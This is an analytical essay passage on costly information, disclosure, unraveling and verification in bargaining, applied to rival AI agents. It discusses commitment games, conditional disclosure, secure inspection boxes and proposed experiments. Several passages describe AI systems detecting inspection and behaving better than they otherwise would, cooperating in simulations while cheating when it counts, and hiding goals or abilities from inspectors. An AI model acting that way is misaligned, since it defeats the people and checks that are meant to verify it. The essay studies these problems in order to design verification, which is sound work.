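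To foresee what GPT-5.2 did under a deadline, Claude and Gemini needed to know how it behaved when time was running out, and a longer record of restraint would not have helped. An agent able to run GPT-5.2 through some practice games with deadlines could have found out in advance, so simulating a rival can be valuable as well as costly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses simpler games, including a version of poker, to look for cases where a model's beliefs about its opponent don't follow from what it observes, or its actions don't follow from those beliefs. Payne's games may contain both kinds of failure, since the models overlooked patterns in the record and sometimes noted a danger without changing their forecasts.

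No experiment appears to charge a language-model agent for information about a rival and measure how its errors change with the price. The nearest case may be Sheriff of Nottingham, one of the games He and colleagues used. In it, a player who inspects a rival's hidden bag gives up the chance of a bribe. The smallest of the ten models ranked first in this game, although it came last overall. But each model's rating in the game also reflects bluffing and negotiation, so it does not show which models inspected at the right times.

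A small change to Payne's simulation would provide a direct test. Researchers could charge each model territory or military strength to see its opponent's past actions, and vary the price. If errors fell roughly in proportion to the price, that would fit sequential sampling or the inspection game. If they nearly disappeared once the price was low, that would fit the mutual-information cost. If they persisted even when the information was free, as many did in Payne's games, the cause would lie in how the models reason about their rivals.

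## Disclosure and inspection as alternatives to spying

The models of spying assume that an agent has to learn about its rival against the rival's will, but a strong rival often wants its strength known. If it could prove its strength, rather than just claim it as a weak rival also could, the agent would not need to spy, and the cost of spying would no longer matter. This is probably the best reply to the argument that costly information will keep rational agents fighting. It applies especially to AI agents, which may become much better than governments at proving things about themselves.

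### Why silence can reveal weakness

Research on what sellers tell buyers suggests that silence may not help a weak rival. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many are in each box and may keep quiet but cannot lie, since a buyer can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label. If a label promises at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box without a label is empty.

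The same reasoning applies to military strength. Suppose a rival's chance of winning a war is 70%, 60%, 50% or 40%, all equally likely, and the rival knows which. Each side would lose 0.2 of the prize by fighting, so they settle by giving the rival a share equal to its average chance of winning, given what the agent knows. If every rival stays silent, that share is 0.55. A rival with a 70% chance can get 0.7 by proving its strength, so it does. The remaining silent rivals average 0.5, so a rival with a 60% chance also does better by proving its strength. That lowers the average to 0.45, and a rival with a 50% chance follows. Only a rival with a 40% chance has no reason to prove its strength, so the agent can infer that a silent rival is the weakest type. Economists call this process unraveling.

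In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

Unraveling depends on several conditions that a crisis may not meet. One is that proving its strength must reduce a rival's payoff only slightly. If proof reduces the payoff by 0.06, a rival with a 50% chance of winning gets 0.44 by proving its strength and 0.45 by staying silent along with the weakest rival. Unraveling then stops halfway, and the agent cannot tell the two weakest rivals apart.

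The agent must also know that a silent rival could have proved its strength. Suppose half of the rivals at each level of strength have no way to prove it. Silence then brings a share of about 0.52, and weak rivals that could have disclosed stay silent, because the agent cannot tell them from strong ones that could not. If war cost each side only 0.1, a rival with a 70% chance of winning and no means of proving it would reject that share and fight. Shavell (1989), in *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation*, modelled a similar situation in which the alternative to settling is a trial. In his model, plaintiffs with weaker cases stay silent, while those with strong cases disclose them if they can substantiate them, and settle for more than silence would have brought.

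Milgrom's buyer can detect any withholding, but an agent may not know how many tests a rival's army has run, and so can't tell whether the rival has left out results. The agent may also be unable to examine everything the rival offers to show it. Milgrom found that when the buyer can take in only a few data points, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better, so it isn't fooled, but it learns less than it would from all the data. Disclosure therefore saves a rationally inattentive agent the work of finding evidence, but the agent must still study it.

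Finally, a strong rival must gain something from proving its strength. In the earlier example of the strong or weak rival, it gained nothing, because it would get 0.6 from either war or a settlement. If proof reduced its payoff even slightly, it would not disclose, so an agent that wanted proof would have to offer slightly more than 0.6. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, where the other side would use full information to take everything above the informed side's fallback. In some equilibria, the informed side does worse than if it had no evidence to disclose.

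### Disclosing a secret on conditions

A country may be unable to prove one fact without revealing another. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of a country that can prove its army's strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also learn where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. Suppose the strong rival from the earlier example has a weak point in one of two places. Attacking the right place would raise the agent's payoff by 0.05 and lower the rival's by 0.15, while attacking the wrong one would lower the agent's by 0.08, so the agent will not guess. If the rival admits inspectors, the agent offers it 0.6 and then attacks the weak point, leaving it with 0.45. If the rival keeps them out and the agent thinks a strong rival is only 30% likely, the agent makes the low offer and the rival gets 0.6 from war. The rival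 therefore refuses inspection, and the two fight.

The rival could avoid this problem if it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this may be difficult for AI agents, because an agent that shares its source code or its neural network's parameters might expose everything it knows.

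Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which the rival reveals its secrets only to an agent that has committed to an acceptable settlement and to not exploiting the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents able to make such commitments always have an efficient equilibrium, meaning one where no side could do better without another doing worse. In the example, an efficient equilibrium avoids war.

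The proof requires strong assumptions. Each agent chooses a program that determines what it will disclose and do, depending on which program the other agent has chosen. An agent can reveal its exact type or reveal nothing, but it cannot fake a type. Each agent must do what its program specifies, even if that means imposing a punishment that also hurts itself. The agents also have the same prior beliefs and can base their actions on a shared random signal.

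Take any settlement that gives each agent, whatever its type, at least what it could expect if the other did its best to punish it. Suppose both agents choose a program that discloses everything and carries out the settlement if the other agent has chosen the same program, and otherwise discloses nothing and punishes the other agent. Each then learns the other's type, so they have all the information the settlement requires. An agent that switches to a different program learns none of the other's secrets and is punished, which leaves it no better off than the settlement would have. The program also avoids a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to disclose first, because what it does depends only on which program the other has chosen.

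In the earlier example, a procedure that always avoided war had to give a weak rival as much as a strong one. When rivals cannot fake their type, however, a peaceful settlement can give 0.6 to a strong rival and 0.3 to a weak one.

But the theorem does not determine which settlement the agents will reach. Some of the peaceful settlements it allows give the agent as little as 0.41 on average, the same as it would expect from going straight to war, and others give it 0.61. In the 2022 version's solution to the weak-point example, each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning, which would give the agent 0.51. The agent can get 0.55 by making its usual low offer, so it would agree to 0.51 only if it expected the rival to reject every other offer and fight. Agents that commit to different settlements could therefore end up at war even if neither is wrong about the other's strength. Clifton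 and colleagues call this problem incompatible commitments and say that better disclosure does not solve it, although agents could commit in advance to bargain again if their first commitments clash.

A rule that demands an identical program is also fragile, because two programs can behave alike without being identical. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates the other and cooperates if the other would cooperate with it. To keep the simulations from running forever, at each level of simulation the program has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking further. If that chance is 1%, an opponent can gain at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff by exploiting it. A smaller chance leaves less to exploit but lengthens the chain of simulations, which takes more computation.

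### Inspecting copies and building a successor

These programs work only if each agent can examine the other's program without reading its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could keep the code for their strategy separate from the code for their private information and show only the strategy code. Alternatively, each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report back only what both agents' programs allowed them to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. The box needs no mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions.

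Clifton and colleagues also describe a "value handshake", in which agents build a joint successor, a new AI system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If the successor took over both sides' forces, it could solve the commitment problem that Fearon described, since a rising power could no longer break the deal. The agents would still need information about each other, because they would have to agree on how much weight the successor gives each side's goals, and a side that seems stronger can demand more.

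An agent that inspects a copy must also know that the copy is real. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard to show that an agent's behaviour follows the code it has shared. Even a faithful copy may not be enough, because the rival could have different systems running elsewhere or stored offline. The rival could let the agent examine the machines it runs on, but this would expose the rival to theft or attack, and the agent would still learn nothing about other machines.

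A copy might also detect the inspection and behave better than the original would. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program deals with a version of this problem by hiding from each program its depth in the simulation. Otherwise, a program could cooperate in simulations and cheat when its action counted. Inspectors of a real AI system would have to make the inspection look like ordinary use, which is harder if the system has information that its owner is negotiating with a rival.

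DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained separately by different developers could read commitments from each other's neural networks unless the developers had deliberately coordinated. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires.

Such methods might also arrive too late. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design a successor. An agent that could do both might still delay making itself more transparent, because a rival could gain a decisive lead while it did the work. If willingness to fight depends on reasoning that nobody can summarise, inspection also requires simulating the rival, which is difficult. Partial progress might not help either, because agents with more credible commitments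 might make more threats.

### When there is nothing to disclose

Disclosure cannot supply information that nobody has. In the model by Gibilisco and colleagues, the receiver does not know its own strength unless it has acquired costly information about it. Unraveling is also weaker when a rival may be uninformed, because an agent cannot tell whether a silent rival is hiding a bad result or never ran the test.

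A duty to disclose every result can change the incentive to learn. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but might not test it if disclosure is mandatory. The four possible strengths from the unraveling example show how this can happen. Suppose the rival does not know its own strength but can find out by running a test that costs 0.03.

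If the rival must disclose any result, and the agent can rely on it to do so, a silent rival must be untested. It gets the average share of 0.55. Testing would also bring it 0.55 on average, minus the 0.03 cost of the test, so it does not test. If the rival may hide bad results, the agent cannot assume that a silent rival is untested. Even if silence still brought 0.55, a rival could test itself in secret, reveal a 70% or 60% chance of winning, and hide anything worse. This would gain it 0.05 on average, which is more than the test costs. Every rival therefore runs the test, unraveling follows, and the rival ends up with 0.52, less than it gets when disclosure is required.

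In this example, the test uses up resources and changes only how the two sides divide the prize. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information. He favoured requiring sellers to disclose, but found that buyers may not acquire information that benefits society unless they are free to keep silent. In a crisis, a government that tests how well its army would fight may learn little except how much it can demand. One that tests its missile-warning system could discover a fault that might have started an accidental war. A duty to publish results could discourage both tests, though only the second clearly benefits everyone.

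The case for a duty to disclose is also weaker when the informed side already knows something before it investigates, as most governments do about their own armies. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure then no longer produces the best outcome. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that may be fined for concealing what it has learned. In this model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes the firm search for less information. Rivals in a crisis usually have no authority above them that could impose a fine.

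Without reliable enforcement, a rival can run many tests and publish only the best result. A missile that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five secret launches, so a film of one successful launch proves little. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who announces one test in advance but can secretly run more. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by picking among the results, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the announced test. AI agents may have particular trouble with this, because they could easily test thousands of copies of themselves and a rival would not know how many results they had discarded.

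### How much verification is enough?

One commenter in the LessWrong thread guessed that agents uninformed enough to fight might also fail to agree on exchanging information. To test this with the example of the strong or weak rival, suppose the agent proposes an inspection and commits to giving the rival 0.6 if it proves strong and 0.3 if it does not. Each type of rival gets as much as it would from war, and offering slightly more than 0.6 would give a strong one a reason to accept. If the inspection is perfect and free, the agent averages 0.61, compared with 0.55 from its usual low offer. Not knowing the rival's type therefore does not prevent the two sides from agreeing to an inspection.

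An inspection that makes mistakes can still be worth having. Let f be the probability that a weak rival fools the inspectors and passes as strong. The agent's average payoff is then 0.61 − 0.21f, so it prefers the inspection as long as f is below 29%. More generally, with q as the probability that the rival is strong, the inspection helps if

f < q × (combined war costs) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − q)],

where 0.3 is the extra share that a weak rival gets by passing.

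| Chance that the rival is strong | War cost to each side | Inspection helps if weak rivals pass less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 7% |
| 30% | 0.01 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.7% |

These results support the more optimistic view that verification can be imperfect and still good enough for a deal. If war would be very destructive, both sides can accept some remaining uncertainty and a small expected loss from cheating. States have made treaties with much cruder verification tools than AI agents might have. Such agents could inspect each other's parameters, keep them in joint custody or train a successor together. They could also rely on other evidence, since a large army or a network of data centres is hard to hide.

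If weak rivals pass 10% of the time, the inspection is worth 0.039 to the agent, so the agent will not pay more than that for it. The agent can also compensate a strong rival for any secrets the inspection exposes, but by at most 0.2, the combined cost of the war it avoids. The agent should be wary of letting the rival set the standard for passing. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose how to test their own assets, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a higher standard would make the market more efficient.

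The commenter's guess is more plausible when the agent does not know how easy the inspection is to fool. Suppose it thinks the inspection is equally likely to be foolproof or to let 80% of weak rivals through. On average, it expects 40% to pass, above the limit of 29%. It therefore rejects the inspection, makes the low offer and fights every strong rival, even if the inspection was foolproof. The agent now lacks information about the rival's ability to deceive inspectors, which another inspection of the same kind would not provide.

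Experiments could help decide between the two views. One team could alter some AI systems to hide a goal or an ability, and another team with full access could try to identify them among unaltered ones. If the inspectors caught most of the altered systems and could predict how many they would miss, the case for disclosure would be much stronger. The case would be weaker if more capable systems passed more often, or if the inspectors could not tell how often they were being fooled. Speed would also matter, because an inspection that takes months is of little use if a rival could win the war in a week.
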